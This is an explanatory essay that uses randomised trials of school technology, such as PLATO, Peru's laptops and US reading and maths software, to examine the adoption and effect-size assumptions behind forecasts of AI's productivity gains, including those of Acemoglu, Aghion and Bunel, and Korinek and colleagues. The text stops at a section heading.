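# What Failed Educational Technology Rollouts Imply for Forecasts of AI Productivity

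## Promises made for school technology and forecasts made for AI

Educational technology is the equipment and software that schools buy for teaching, such as film projectors in the 1920s, computer terminals in the 1970s, and later laptops, exercise software and AI tutors. According to Vander Ark's Hoover Institution essay *Unfulfilled Promise*, American schools were spending about $44 billion a year on it and on related staff training by 2022, or roughly $750 a pupil. Inventors, sellers and reformers promised large gains from each new wave. Researchers tested many of the purchases against control groups and mostly found gains far smaller than promised, though some programmes did well.

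Economists, banks and AI companies expect AI to raise output per hour of labour, but their estimates of the yearly gain differ by more than a factor of ten. These forecasts depend on assumptions about how many people will use the technology, how much it will help them, and how long organisations will take to reorganise around it. The school evaluations provide evidence on all three, but only from one kind of institution. Some cover trials in a few schools, and others cover rollouts (deployments across many schools, firms or offices).

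### A century of promises

Thomas Edison, who had film equipment to sell, made the best-known early promise. In November 1922 he told *McClure's* magazine that film would largely replace textbooks within "a few years". He put the efficiency of schoolbooks at about two per cent and said film could reach a hundred, but cited no measurement for either figure. Muninn's *Thomas Edison's Education Predictions* (2025), compiled from the original magazines, documents his other claims. In 1911 he proposed renting films to schools for eight dollars a week, noting that this would not hire much of a teacher. In 1913 he predicted that the school system would change completely within ten years. In 1925, when schools still used textbooks, he allowed another ten years and blamed educators for failing to respond. *The Educational Screen*, a journal about film in teaching, called his earlier textbook forecast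 a "pompous absurdity".

The computer version began at the University of Illinois with PLATO, a system that set a student questions and gave feedback on the answers. *Will AI in education succeed?* (Olsen and Thomas, 2026) dates its unveiling to May 1959, while *The PLATO system* (Driscoll, 1987) dates the completed design of the first version, which had one terminal, to 1960. In 1972 the National Science Foundation, which funds research for the US government, committed $5 million, later $8 million, to a version that could in principle run 4,000 terminals and deliver ten million hours of instruction a year. By autumn 1976 there were 900 terminals at 140 sites. Users had logged about two million hours in nearly four years, about a twentieth of the yearly rate that the full design allowed. Control Data Corporation, the computer maker that acquired the marketing rights, had spent some $900 million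 on PLATO, according to a 1984 estimate.

Later promises relied on a figure from Benjamin Bloom, an educational psychologist at the University of Chicago. In a 1984 essay, "The 2 Sigma Problem", he claimed that one-to-one tutoring by a person raises achievement by two standard deviations. The standard deviation (SD, or sigma) measures how widely scores spread around their average. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of two SDs would move an average pupil above about 98 in every 100. Bloom's "problem" was that no school system could afford a tutor for each child, so he asked for cheaper methods that came close. Software developers took up the challenge, and in 2001 Albert Corbett of Carnegie Mellon University claimed that computer tutors were "solving the two sigma problem".

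The evidence for the number was thin. Paul von Hippel, in Education Next's *Two-Sigma Tutoring* (2024), traced it to the dissertations of two of Bloom's doctoral students, Joanne Anania and Arthur Burke. He thought well of their small, careful experiments, in which tutored pupils beat the whole-class group by two SD. But the experiments lasted three weeks, and the final test covered only the topic just taught, probability or map-making, which Anania and Burke had picked because the pupils did not know it. Tutored pupils also got extra quizzes, corrections and retests. Another group got the quizzes and corrections without a tutor and gained about 1.1 SD, which leaves about 0.9 for the tutoring.

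Other researchers have found much smaller average effects. A 1982 review of 65 tutoring studies found an average effect of 0.33 SD, with 0.84 SD on tests written by the studies' own researchers and 0.27 SD on standardised tests. A 2020 review of 96 studies found an average of 0.37 SD, and no study reached 2 SD.

In 2005 Nicholas Negroponte of the MIT Media Lab proposed a "$100 laptop" for children in poor countries, on the theory that owning a computer would itself help a child learn. Peru handed out about 900,000 of these laptops, and Olsen and Thomas report no measurable effect there on maths or reading.

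In his 2023 TED talk, *How AI Could Save (Not Destroy) Education*, Sal Khan introduced Khanmigo, the AI tutor from Khan Academy, the non-profit he runs, which offers free lessons and exercises. He showed Bloom's chart of tutored pupils' scores, whose curves Bloom had drawn by hand without fitting them to data. Khan promised an AI tutor to every student on the planet and spoke of "probably the biggest positive transformation that education has ever seen". Three years later, in the Miami Herald's *Khan Academy’s founder says AI tutoring revolution hasn't come for education, yet*, he called the chatbot "a non-event" for a lot of students. He does not accept that AI tutoring has failed. In *Khanmigo’s First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI*, he writes that the first version changed learning less than he had hoped, and that his team has since built the tutor into the exercises so that pupils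 no longer have to think of asking for help.

Of these promises, only Bloom's gives a figure for learning, and Khan borrowed it. Edison's hundred per cent has no unit. The 4,000 terminals and the $100 price are targets for equipment, and a project could meet either without teaching anyone anything.

### How a trial measures a gain

Pupils learn something every year whatever their school buys, and schools that buy technology early tend to have more money or more enthusiastic head teachers. Comparing scores before and after a purchase, or buyers with non-buyers, mixes the effects of these factors with the effect of the technology. In a randomised trial, researchers assign pupils, classes or schools by lot either to get the programme or to carry on as before, as the control group. If the numbers are large enough, the two groups differ on average only by the programme and a little chance, so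 the gap in their later scores is an estimate of the programme's effect.

Tests differ in length and marking, so researchers divide the gap between the programme and control groups' average scores by the standard deviation of the scores. The result is the effect size. If the control group averages 500 points on a test whose standard deviation is 100, and the programme group averages 510, the effect size is 10/100, or 0.1 SD. On a bell curve, a gain of 0.1 SD moves a pupil from the 50th percentile of the control group to the 54th. The same gain moves a pupil from the 10th percentile only to the 12th, because scores are less crowded towards the ends of the curve.

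| Effect size | Middle pupil moves to | An example, from Education Next |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 SD | 52nd percentile | Private tutoring that Chicago's school district bought between 2008 and 2012 |
| 0.10 SD | 54th percentile | The most that the majority of educational programmes achieve, in a 2020 review by Matthew Kraft of Brown University |
| 0.37 SD | 64th percentile | Average of the tutoring studies in the other 2020 review |
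| 2.00 SD | 98th percentile | Bloom's claim |

Many pupils who receive a software licence never log in, so one trial can yield two quite different answers. The intent-to-treat effect is the average effect on everyone to whom the school offered the technology, whether or not they used it. The effect on users is the estimated effect on those who used it as intended. Researchers cannot get at the effect on users by comparing pupils who logged in with pupils who did not, since the keen ones would probably have done better anyway. They work back from the lottery instead. If nobody in the control group had the software, and the offer did nothing for pupils who ignored it, then:

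intent-to-treat effect = share of pupils who used it × effect on users

If a fifth of pupils used the software and the intent-to-treat effect was 0.04 SD, the effect on users was 0.04/0.2, or 0.2 SD. Both figures are correct. A school that paid for licences for every pupil got an average gain of 0.04 SD, while the 0.2 SD applies only to the pupils who took up this particular offer. Assuming that the other four-fifths would gain as much if required to use the software is a guess, and often an optimistic one.

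### What counts as a failed rollout

The equation also helps clarify what people mean when they say that a rollout failed. Sometimes they mean that hardly anyone used the technology. Vander Ark cites a pre-pandemic survey in which schools used only 16 per cent of their learning-software licences as intended, and another study in which 67 per cent of software products went unused. With so little use, the intent-to-treat effect will be close to zero however good the software is.

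The National Science Foundation spent a further $2 million to have the Educational Testing Service, a large American testing organisation, evaluate PLATO in community colleges. Driscoll reports that the evaluators found no significant effect on achievement or on how many students dropped out. Students and staff liked the system, and few students thought it boring or dehumanising.

A gain can also appear in a trial and vanish at scale. Tutoring is a rough example, since the programmes being compared are not the same. Von Hippel compares average effects of a third of a standard deviation or more in trials with the results of private tutoring that four large American school districts bought for disadvantaged pupils between 2008 and 2012. The districts paid $1,100 to $2,000 per eligible pupil. Pupils got about half an hour a week, usually in a group, and only Chicago saw any positive effect,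 the 0.06 SD in the table.

Whether a result counts as a failure depends on the forecast. A programme that adds 0.1 standard deviations succeeds against a forecast of zero and is respectable beside the programmes in Kraft's review, but it fails against Bloom because it delivers a twentieth of the gain he led people to expect. Von Hippel would call a gain of a third of a standard deviation "a huge triumph" if an AI tutor could deliver it cheaply, on a large scale and on a broad test.

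The people around PLATO disagreed about what its evaluation should measure. The Testing Service wanted to know whether students learned more in real colleges. The Illinois team wanted PLATO judged as a delivery system, regardless of the quality of its lessons, and objected that authors were still rewriting those lessons during the evaluation. The evaluators did conclude that PLATO worked well for delivering interactive material, so the team could claim some success. People can have the same kind of dispute over an AI forecast unless its author states in advance what will rise, by how much and by when.

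### From test scores to productivity

AI forecasters seldom deal in standard deviations. Most use one of two economic measures. Labour productivity is output divided by hours worked. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output relative to the combined input of labour and capital, where capital means machines, buildings and software. A firm can raise its labour productivity simply by giving each worker more equipment, and TFP strips that part out. In growth rates:

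labour productivity growth ≈ TFP growth + (capital's share of income × growth in capital per hour worked)

If output per hour rises by 2 per cent, capital per hour rises by 3 per cent, and a third of national income goes to the owners of capital, then extra capital accounts for one percentage point of the growth and total factor productivity (TFP) for the other. This matters for AI because companies are buying many chips and data centres, which can raise labour productivity without raising TFP. Forecasting a one-point gain in labour productivity is therefore a weaker claim than forecasting the same gain in TFP.

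A school's output is learning, and most of its labour is teachers' time. Vander Ark finds that technology has not improved labour productivity in American schools. Pupils per teacher have fallen since 1990, by the equivalent of four extra teachers in a typical elementary school, while equipment and software have added to costs. He also thinks that schools probably added the teachers for other reasons and seldom bought technology to save labour, so the figures are poor evidence of how much labour a school could save if it tried.

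Productivity can rise even when a trial finds no difference in scores. If students learn as much from a terminal as from a teacher, and the terminal is cheaper, the college gets the same learning for less money. But Driscoll reports that PLATO's evaluators noted that a machine that frees a teacher's time pays for itself only if the teacher does something useful with that time. The same applies to an AI assistant that saves an office worker an hour a day.

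Standard deviations of test scores cannot be converted into percentage points of economic growth, so the school record cannot be used to estimate how large AI's effect on the economy will be. Proportions carry over better, such as the share of people with access who use a technology, or the share of a trial's effect that remains after a rollout.

### Why schools, of all places

A reference class is the set of past cases on which forecasters base their expectations. Schooling is one of the few sectors where institutions made large technology purchases and researchers tested them against control groups, using an outcome they could compare across programmes. Factories and offices look like a more natural reference class for AI, but companies almost never chose at random which branches would get computers and software, and many did not measure the results at all. Vander Ark cites a study by the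 consultancy EY in which three in five companies did not know how much they spent on technology or what value they got from it.

Olsen and Thomas, writing for the Brookings Institution, connect the record of school technology to AI in education. They read two decades of studies from low- and middle-income countries as showing that results depended on whether the technology supported teachers or replaced them, on electricity, connectivity and training, and on whether anyone measured learning rather than devices delivered. They argue that current AI rollouts are testing all of these conditions again. Their claim is about AI in schools, and applying it to law firms and warehouses requires a further argument.

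Schools and firms differ in some obvious ways. A pupil who gives her exercise to a chatbot gets a finished exercise but learns nothing, whereas an accounts department that gives it an invoice gets the processed invoice it needed. A school that ignores a useful tool will usually still be open the following year, but a firm with competitors cannot count on that.

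## Write the productivity forecast as a product of factors

Economists who forecast what AI will do for productivity often treat the economy as a long list of tasks, such as reviewing a contract or answering a customer's complaint. They estimate how much of GDP goes on exposed tasks (those that AI could do or speed up), in what share of that work people will use AI, and how much it will save them there. Then they multiply:

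TFP gain = GDP share of exposed tasks × share of them where AI is used × average cost saving × labour share

Many forecasts of AI productivity take their formula from the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu's *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), which first circulated in 2024. Acemoglu derived it from a theorem that Charles Hulten published in 1978. In an efficient economy, when an activity becomes cheaper, total factor productivity (TFP) rises by roughly the percentage fall in its cost multiplied by its share of GDP. Suppose handling invoices takes up 2 per cent of GDP and becomes 10 per cent cheaper. The economy can process the same invoices and spend the freed 0.2 per cent of GDP on something else, so TFP rises by about 0.2 per cent. Adding up these savings over all the tasks that AI affects gives the total gain in TFP.

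The product includes the labour share because most trials of AI at work measure the time workers save, but a task also uses machines, premises and software. If labour makes up 57 per cent of a task's cost, a 40 per cent saving on labour cuts the total cost by only about 23 per cent.

Because the factors multiply, halving any one of them halves the result. Moderate disagreements about each factor can therefore compound into a very large disagreement about the total.

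### Two forecasts, ten times apart

Acemoglu put the four factors at 20, 23, 27 and 53.5 per cent:

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066

This is a gain of 0.66 per cent over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. In June 2024 Aghion and Bunel, in *AI and Growth* (2024), put their own figures into the same formula:

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 = 0.068

Their forecast gain is 6.8 per cent over ten years, or 0.68 points a year. Replacing Acemoglu's inputs with theirs one at a time raises the total from 0.66 per cent to 2.0 (exposure), 4.3 (use), 6.4 (saving) and 6.8 (labour share). On a logarithmic scale, which turns multiplication into addition, exposure accounts for nearly half of the gap, use for a third and the saving for a sixth.

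Acemoglu's exposure figure of 20 per cent comes from researchers who rated whether language models could greatly reduce the time each task takes. Aghion and Bunel preferred an estimate of 60 per cent for the United States, from researchers who started with the abilities that jobs require. That estimate is a share of tasks, and Aghion and Bunel treated it as a share of GDP by assuming that exposed tasks do not cluster in a few sectors.

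For the second factor, Acemoglu used an estimate from a study of computer vision, software that recognises what is in an image. The researchers estimated that at current costs American firms would find AI worth paying for in 23 per cent of the tasks it could do. Aghion and Bunel objected that this figure covers only one kind of AI and that using it assumes the cost of AI will stay the same for a decade. If computing costs keep falling by 22 per cent a year, the same study's figures imply that about half of the tasks will be worth automating within ten years, or 80 per cent if costs fall by 50 per cent a year.

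The saving depends on which trials a forecaster averages. Acemoglu averaged two, a 14 per cent gain for customer-service staff and a 40 per cent gain for people doing analysts' writing tasks, to get 27 per cent. He left out a trial in which programmers gained 56 per cent because he thought the task too narrow. Aghion and Bunel included that trial. They also used 25 per cent for the customer-service staff, because they read the results as showing further improvement after the first month, and their average was 40 per cent.

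The labour shares hardly differ, and Aghion and Bunel believed that they were using Acemoglu's own figure.

Neither result is a firm estimate. When Aghion and Bunel ran the lowest and then the highest published value of every input through the formula, the results ranged from 0.07 to 1.24 points a year. They also made estimates without using tasks, by comparing AI with earlier technologies. If AI matches the digital wave in the United States after 1995, growth in output per hour rises by 0.8 points a year, and if it matches electricity in Europe in the 1920s, by 1.3. These figures are for labour productivity, so they should be higher than a TFP estimate. In *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026) used estimates for 65 American industries to project gains of up to 0.9 points of TFP growth a year over the next decade, with the largest gains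 in knowledge-intensive services.

### Three scenarios for 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026), by Korinek, Jones and colleagues, comes from the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, which has an obvious interest in the subject. It uses the same product of factors but lets each factor change month by month until 2030. It also replaces the share of tasks where AI would be profitable with the diffusion share, the share of exposed work in which people actually use AI. If a law firm reviews 100 contracts and uses AI on 40 of them, the diffusion share for that task is 40 per cent.

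The saving is measured in logarithms, so 0.30 means output per hour on the task rises by 35 per cent, 0.45 means 57 per cent, and 0.80 means it more than doubles. The annual rates in the table come from the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online calculator whose inputs readers can change.

| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Korinek and colleagues, modest | Substantial | Extreme |
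|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed tasks | 20% | 60% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share where AI is used | 23% | 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Saving | 27% | 40% | 0.30 (log) | 0.45 (log) | 0.80 (log) |
| Labour share | 53.5% | 57% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| TFP gain | 0.66% in 10 years | 6.8% in 10 years | 0.7% by 2030 | 3.1% by 2030 | 13.4% by 2030 |
| Points a year | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.51 | 2.10 |

Multiplying the factors in the substantial column gives 3.2 per cent, slightly more than the published 3.1, because Hulten's theorem is exact only for small changes. Korinek and colleagues assume that tasks complement each other, so a firm with cheap contract reviews still needs people to negotiate the contracts. As AI makes a task cheaper, the economy spends a smaller share of its income on it, and further savings on that task raise productivity less. The gap is larger in the extreme scenario, where the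 product is 14.4 per cent and the published figure is 13.4.

All three scenarios start from the same estimates for mid-2026. Exposure is 14 per cent, based on records of the tasks for which workers use Anthropic's assistant Claude. Diffusion is 10 per cent. In late 2025 the US Census Bureau found that 18 per cent of firms used AI, but Korinek and colleagues chose a lower number because they reasoned that these firms used it on few tasks and only some of the time. Multiplying exposure by diffusion gives the share of the economy's work that involved AI, about 1.4 per cent. By 2030 that share is 4 per cent in the modest scenario, 12 per cent in the substantial one and 30 per cent in the extreme one.

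The 2030 inputs are assumptions that the team chose to span the range of published views, and the team attaches no probabilities to the scenarios. Diffusion matters more here than in the 2024 papers. The extreme result is about nineteen times the modest one, and diffusion differs more between the two scenarios than either of the other two inputs that vary. Diffusion also drives the timing of the gains. Between mid-2026 and 2030, the extreme scenario multiplies exposure by 3.6, the saving by 1.8 and diffusion by six, so AI's contribution to TFP grows about 38-fold. On a logarithmic scale, half of that increase comes from people using AI on work it could already help with.

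Korinek and colleagues also asked 10,980 American adults what they expected. The median respondent thought AI would be able to do a great deal by 2030 (an exposure of 44 per cent), but that people would use it for only 40 per cent of what it could do. With these answers, the model gave a result close to the substantial scenario. About 30 per cent of respondents expected AI to save no time at all, even on tasks that suit it.

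TFP growth is only part of GDP growth. In the extreme scenario, a TFP gain of 13.4 per cent comes with GDP 32 per cent higher than it would be without AI, mainly because investors respond to higher returns by building a 56 per cent larger capital stock. GDP grows 15.4 per cent over the year to January 2030 in that scenario, compared with 5.4 per cent in the substantial scenario, 2.4 per cent in the modest one and 2 per cent without AI. In the fastest year of the 1990s dot-com boom, GDP grew 4.7 per cent.

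### What the formula leaves out

The formula adds up savings on work that people already do. It gives no weight to new products, because they have no share of GDP before they exist, and it misses most of what AI does for people outside paid work. Korinek and colleagues also leave out robotics, which is largely why they stop at 2030.

Faster research is a bigger omission. Cheaper tasks raise the level of output once, while a technology that helps people invent things can raise growth for much longer. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) compares the first kind of gain to the light bulb, which raised productivity growth only while people were adopting it, and the second to the microscope. Aghion and Bunel excluded faster research and said that their estimate might therefore be a lower bound. They were also cautious about how much it would add, since an AI system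 can suggest millions of new materials but a laboratory still has to test them. They also thought that a few large firms' control of data and computing power could hold growth back.

Korinek and colleagues did include research, and found that it added little by 2030. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas ends up only 0.6 per cent larger than without AI. Ideas get harder to find as the stock grows, research still depends on physical work, and the gains take decades to accumulate. But in their model new ideas do not make AI better at automating tasks, so if AI speeds up AI research, that effect has to enter through the saving they assume for 2030. They say their figure for research is probably a lower bound and that the model cannot produce the explosive growth some other economists have described.

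### Forecasts of ten per cent and more

People who build AI often forecast much faster growth. Moll and Imas (2026) list several examples in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that AI could raise growth to about 10 to 15 per cent a year, though Princeton's (2026) notes on a seminar by the economist Nick Bloom give his range as 10 to 20 per cent. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in "Situational Awareness" that growth could reach 30 per cent a year or more within the decade. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advised people to plan for the economy to double in the 2030s, which Moll and Imas read as growth of 100 per cent a year.

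In October 2026 Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark told the annual meeting of the International Monetary Fund and World Bank about company models in which AI raises American GDP from $30 trillion to $44 trillion by 2030. He admitted that this sounds outlandish, according to The News International's *AI could boost US GDP to $44 trillion by 2030* (2026). The newspaper's headline calls the figure a forecast. The 47 per cent rise is close to the 49 per cent growth in GDP between 2024 and 2030 in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, and they say that their scenarios are not predictions.

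Other models produce similar rates. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that growth in its GATE simulation may exceed 20 per cent once AI has automated 30 per cent of economically useful tasks, which was less automation than the researchers expected.

The formula can also show what 10 per cent GDP growth would require. Korinek and colleagues assume that, without AI, the labour force grows by about 0.3 per cent a year and TFP by 1 per cent. If capital grows as fast as output and labour earns 60 per cent of income, 10 per cent growth needs TFP growth of about 5.8 per cent, of which AI must supply 4.8 points. Dividing by the labour share, the product of exposure, use and saving would have to rise by 8 points a year. With a saving of 0.45, AI would have to take on a further 18 per cent of all work every year. With a saving of 0.80, it would have to take on 10 per cent, and since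 cognitive jobs make up only 62 per cent of employment, that work would run out after about six years. To sustain 10 per cent growth, AI would then have to improve steadily at the tasks it already did, move into physical work or speed up research.

This calculation is rough, and it overstates the TFP needed if automation draws in a lot of capital. In the extreme scenario, for example, GDP growth of 15.4 per cent comes with TFP growth of 7.3 per cent. But it shows why a model can produce double-digit growth for a year or two much more easily than for a decade.

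The economists Moll and Imas think that the explosion in AI capabilities has already started and will continue. They expect its effects to reach GDP only with "long and variable lags", a phrase they adapt from Milton Friedman on monetary policy, and consider growth above 10 per cent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. Their baseline is 4 to 5 per cent. They also note correctly that Anthropic's model reaches double-digit growth only in its extreme scenario. That scenario has no probability attached, so it is not evidence for either side.

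Growth forecasts have also risen since 2024. Aghion and Bunel's paper was the optimistic one that year, and adding its 0.68 points to baseline American growth, with some extra capital, gives about 3 per cent. In 2026, two people arguing against rapid growth expect considerably more.

Moll, though not Imas, has bet money on his view. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) specifies what has to rise, by how much and by when. Moll and Andrew Ho, who are betting against fast growth, lose if American real GDP per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15 per cent above its highest level of a year or more earlier. Because the baseline is the previous peak, a rebound from a recession does not count. The philosopher William MacAskill staked $10,000 against Moll's $40,000, and Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $25,000 each against $200,000 from Ho.

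At odds of four to one, the bet is worth taking for Moll only if he thinks the chance of such growth is below 20 per cent, and for MacAskill only if he thinks it is above that. In the extreme scenario, MacAskill would win by about the start of 2030. But if growth were 12 per cent a year from 2028 onwards, Moll would win the bet even though the essay would be wrong.

### The factors that school evidence can inform

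The two middle factors of the formula multiply just as use and the effect on users do in a school trial. Multiplying Acemoglu's 23 per cent by his 27 per cent gives an average labour saving of 6 per cent across all exposed work, including work where nobody uses AI. Aghion and Bunel's figures give 20 per cent. A school trial measures the equivalent product after a real purchase, and often measures both of its parts too.

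The 2024 papers count a task as done with AI once AI would pay for itself there. Schools bought software that they evidently thought was worth the price, but in the survey that Vander Ark cites, they used 16 per cent of the licences as intended. The diffusion share allows for such a gap, but forecasters still have to choose its value, and surveys of firms are a poor guide. In the survey that Bloom presented at Princeton, about 70 per cent of firms used AI, but executives used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

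School evidence also bears on the saving, because it can show how much of an effect measured in a small trial remains when ordinary staff use the technology under ordinary conditions. It cannot show the size of the saving, since test scores do not convert into hours. The customer-service and programming studies behind the 27 and 40 per cent figures count as small because each covers one firm or one kind of task. Hulten's theorem also assumes that the economy puts freed time to use, and PLATO's evaluators warned that colleges could not take this for granted.

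Evidence from schools cannot improve estimates of the labour share, which comes from national accounts. It also cannot help estimate exposure, because we can't learn from the record of film projectors and computer terminals whether a language model can review a contract. Even if school evidence completely settled the values for use and saving, Acemoglu's forecast and Aghion and Bunel's would still differ by a factor of three.

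The school record also contains no evidence about AI that speeds up research, since none of the programmes helped anyone develop a better programme. A reader who expects AI to improve itself quickly has good reason to set exposure and saving well above the figures in the table, but will still need a figure for use.

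## Establish what past school technology programmes delivered

The best intent-to-treat evidence on very large school technology programmes comes from Peru's laptops for rural schools and from reading and mathematics software that the US government tested in 132 schools. Neither produced a statistically significant gain in average test scores. Trials of mathematics software have generally had better results, with gains typically between 0.05 and 0.20 standard deviations.

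### Laptops in rural Peru

Peru bought more of Negroponte's laptops than any other country. They cost about $200 each instead of the promised $100, and Peru was spending about $438 a year on each primary pupil. Each laptop came with 39 applications and about 200 e-books, but hardly any of the rural schools had an internet connection.

A lottery decided which schools on the government's list would get the laptops. *Technology and Child Development* (Cristia, Ibarrarán and colleagues, 2012) compared 319 of these schools after about 15 months. Schools in the programme had 1.18 computers per pupil, against 0.12 in the control schools. In the week before the survey, 82 per cent of their pupils had used a computer at school, against 26 per cent in the control schools.

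The average effect on mathematics and language scores was 0.003 standard deviations (SD), with a standard error of 0.055. The true effect usually lies within about two standard errors of the estimate, which here means between roughly −0.1 and 0.1 SD. The result therefore ruled out very large learning gains, but not a gain as large as most successful educational programmes achieve.

Fifteen months may also be too short for teachers to work out what to do with a new tool. Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues (2025), in *Laptops in the long run*, tested that explanation over ten years in 531 other schools from the same lottery, 296 with the programme and 235 without. In the programme schools, laptops per pupil rose from zero to one by the end of 2009. The researchers compared second-graders' results in the national exams every year until 2016. Pooling all the years, they could rule out gains above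 0.05 SD in mathematics and 0.03 SD in reading with 95 per cent confidence. The yearly estimates for mathematics in the working paper, *Laptops in the Long-Run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2024), range from −0.20 to 0.08 SD, with no upward trend as schools gained experience.

The second-graders who sat the exams had had laptops for two years at most, so the researchers also followed individual pupils to measure the effects of keeping a laptop throughout primary school. In 2013 they tested fifth- and sixth-graders, who had had laptops for about four years. These pupils scored 0.06 SD higher than the control group in mathematics and 0.04 SD higher in reading, gaps that chance could easily produce. By eighth grade the gaps were 0.03 SD or less.

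The comparison also weakened over time because the government began sending laptops to control schools in 2011, and by 2019 those schools had about 0.4 laptops per pupil. Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of the One Laptop per Child Program in Peru*, report that their findings also hold for the earlier years, when the difference in access was larger.

The programme may have slightly harmed pupils' progress through school. Each year, the share of pupils who moved up a grade was one percentage point lower in the programme schools than in the control schools, where it was 87 per cent. The evidence for this effect is weak, because testing many outcomes makes some look significant by chance. After the researchers corrected for this, the difference was only just significant at a lenient 10 per cent threshold, according to VoxDev's *One Laptop per Child* (2025).

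*Laptops in the Long-Run* is more cautious about pupils' later schooling in its published version than in the working paper. A 2024 abstract reported "negative and significant" effects on finishing primary and secondary school on time, while the 2025 abstract reported no significant effects on completion. The estimates hardly changed. The estimated drop in on-time primary completion went from 2.2 percentage points to 2.1, and the drop in on-time university applications went from 2.3 to 2.2. Neither estimate is precise enough to exclude zero.

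Classroom teaching changed little. In a 2013 survey of 140 of the schools, teachers in the programme reported using computers in class for 0.8 hours a week more than the 3.7 hours reported in control schools. That difference could be due to chance, even though programme schools had more than four times as many of the laptops per pupil. The plan was to give every teacher 40 hours of training, but only 63 per cent reported receiving any, against 28 per cent in control schools. The programme teachers' digital skills did not measurably improve.

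Pupils learned to operate the laptops, scoring 0.41 SD higher on a test of that skill. But Cristia and colleagues had already found from the computers' logs that much of the use was for word processing, the calculator, games, music and recording. The laptops had no software tied directly to the mathematics and language curriculum, and teachers had no clear instructions about which activities to use for which lessons.

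The laptops may have helped with more general mental skills. After 15 months, pupils scored 0.11 SD higher on an average of three tests of abstract reasoning, verbal fluency and processing speed, which Cristia and colleagues equate to about five months of normal progress. In the 2013 survey, the gain on a similar index was 0.14 SD. Neither result was significant at the usual 5 per cent level, and Cueto and colleagues conclude that there is no strong evidence of an effect on cognitive skills. But the 2013 survey covered fewer schools and its estimate is no smaller than the first, so a modest benefit remains quite possible.

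Results from other laptop programmes vary. Cristia and colleagues cite a study of 27 schools in Uruguay that found gains in mathematics and language, and a study of a small pilot in Nepal that found no gain in mathematics and a loss in language. Neither study assigned laptops by lottery. In Lima, Beuermann, Cristia and colleagues (2015), in *One Laptop per Child at Home*, used a lottery to hand out about 1,000 laptops for home use. Pupils used computers more at home and somewhat less elsewhere, and their school achievement did not improve.

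### Reading and mathematics software in American schools

Peru mostly bought hardware. Software that teaches a subject directly ought to have a better chance of raising scores, and the research on it looked promising when the US Congress called for a national trial in the No Child Left Behind Act. A 1994 review by James Kulik estimated that computer-based teaching raised exam scores by an average of 0.30 SD. A 2001 review by Murphy and colleagues estimated average gains of 0.35 SD in reading and 0.45 SD in mathematics.

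Many of the underlying studies were poor. Half the studies in another review had fewer than 50 pupils, and many had no proper control group. Researchers connected with the seller of a reading program called Fast ForWord ran one trial of it. They assigned pupils by lottery but then dropped those who had not completed the program, which defeated the purpose of the lottery. The economists Cecilia Rouse and Alan Krueger ran their own trial of Fast ForWord and found no gain on a standardised reading test.

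*Effectiveness of Reading and Mathematics Software Products* (Dynarski, Agodini and colleagues, 2007) reports the first year of the national trial. Companies submitted 160 products, and the Department of Education chose 16, favouring those with some evidence that they worked. Three came from Plato Learning, which had inherited the PLATO name. The researchers recruited 33 school districts, mostly with many poor pupils, and randomly assigned 439 volunteer teachers within each school to use a product or teach as usual. The companies trained the teachers, and the researchers paid for extra computers and headphones where schools needed them. Most schools buying the software themselves would probably get less support, although the teachers in the trial were using it for the first time.

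| First year of the trial | Pupils | Average hours of use | Licence per pupil | Gain over control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-grade reading | 2,619 | about 30 | $100 | 0.03 SD |
| Fourth-grade reading | 2,265 | 7 for one product, 20 for another | $96 | 0.02 SD |
| Sixth-grade mathematics | 3,136 | 17 | $18 | 0.07 SD |
| Algebra | 1,404 | 15 | $15 | 0.8 percentage points fewer correct answers |

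None of these differences was statistically significant, so chance alone would often produce gaps as large. However, the researchers designed the trial to detect gains of 0.25 SD or more in each grade, and it could have missed smaller real gains. In sixth-grade mathematics, the true effect is likely between about −0.02 and 0.16 SD, so a worthwhile gain is still possible, but not one close to the 0.45 SD in Murphy's review.

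Between 88 and 92 per cent of teachers, depending on the grade, said they would use the software again, but their confidence in the training fell once lessons began. At the end of the initial training, 95 per cent of first-grade teachers thought it had prepared them adequately. By the middle of the autumn, only 60 per cent still thought so.

Campuzano, Dynarski and colleagues (2009), in *Effectiveness of Reading and Mathematics Software Products*, added a second year to the trial, with new pupils and ten of the products, to test whether the software worked better once teachers had a year's experience with it. Only 115 teachers stayed for both years. Effects on reading did not change significantly, effects on algebra improved, and effects on sixth-grade mathematics got worse. In these teachers' first-grade classes, average use fell from 2,556 minutes a year to 1,182, even though nearly all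 first-grade teachers had said they would use the products again.

The second report also estimated the effect of each of the ten products. LeapTrack, which gave fourth-graders reading practice, had a significant effect of about 0.09 SD. Of the other nine estimates, five were positive and four negative, and none was significant. Even if none of the ten products worked, there would be about a one-in-five chance of at least one significant gain, so LeapTrack's result is only moderate evidence in its favour.

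Cognitive Tutor, an algebra course with software, was one of the nine. It grew out of the research at Carnegie Mellon that Corbett had described as solving the two sigma problem, and an earlier trial with eight junior high school teachers had found that it raised scores on an end-of-course test. In the federal trial, pupils who used it scored 1.3 percentage points lower than the control group on a version of the same test. Chance could explain that gap too, but the result was far from a gain of two standard deviations.

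The federal trial was large and careful, but its products date from the early 2000s, and pupils used most of them for well under an hour a week. Campuzano and colleagues warn that other districts might have different experiences and that the findings are one element in a larger body of research. The trial still shows how a set of award-winning products performed in ordinary classrooms when someone other than the seller measured the results.

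### Israel, subsidised internet and the Los Angeles iPads

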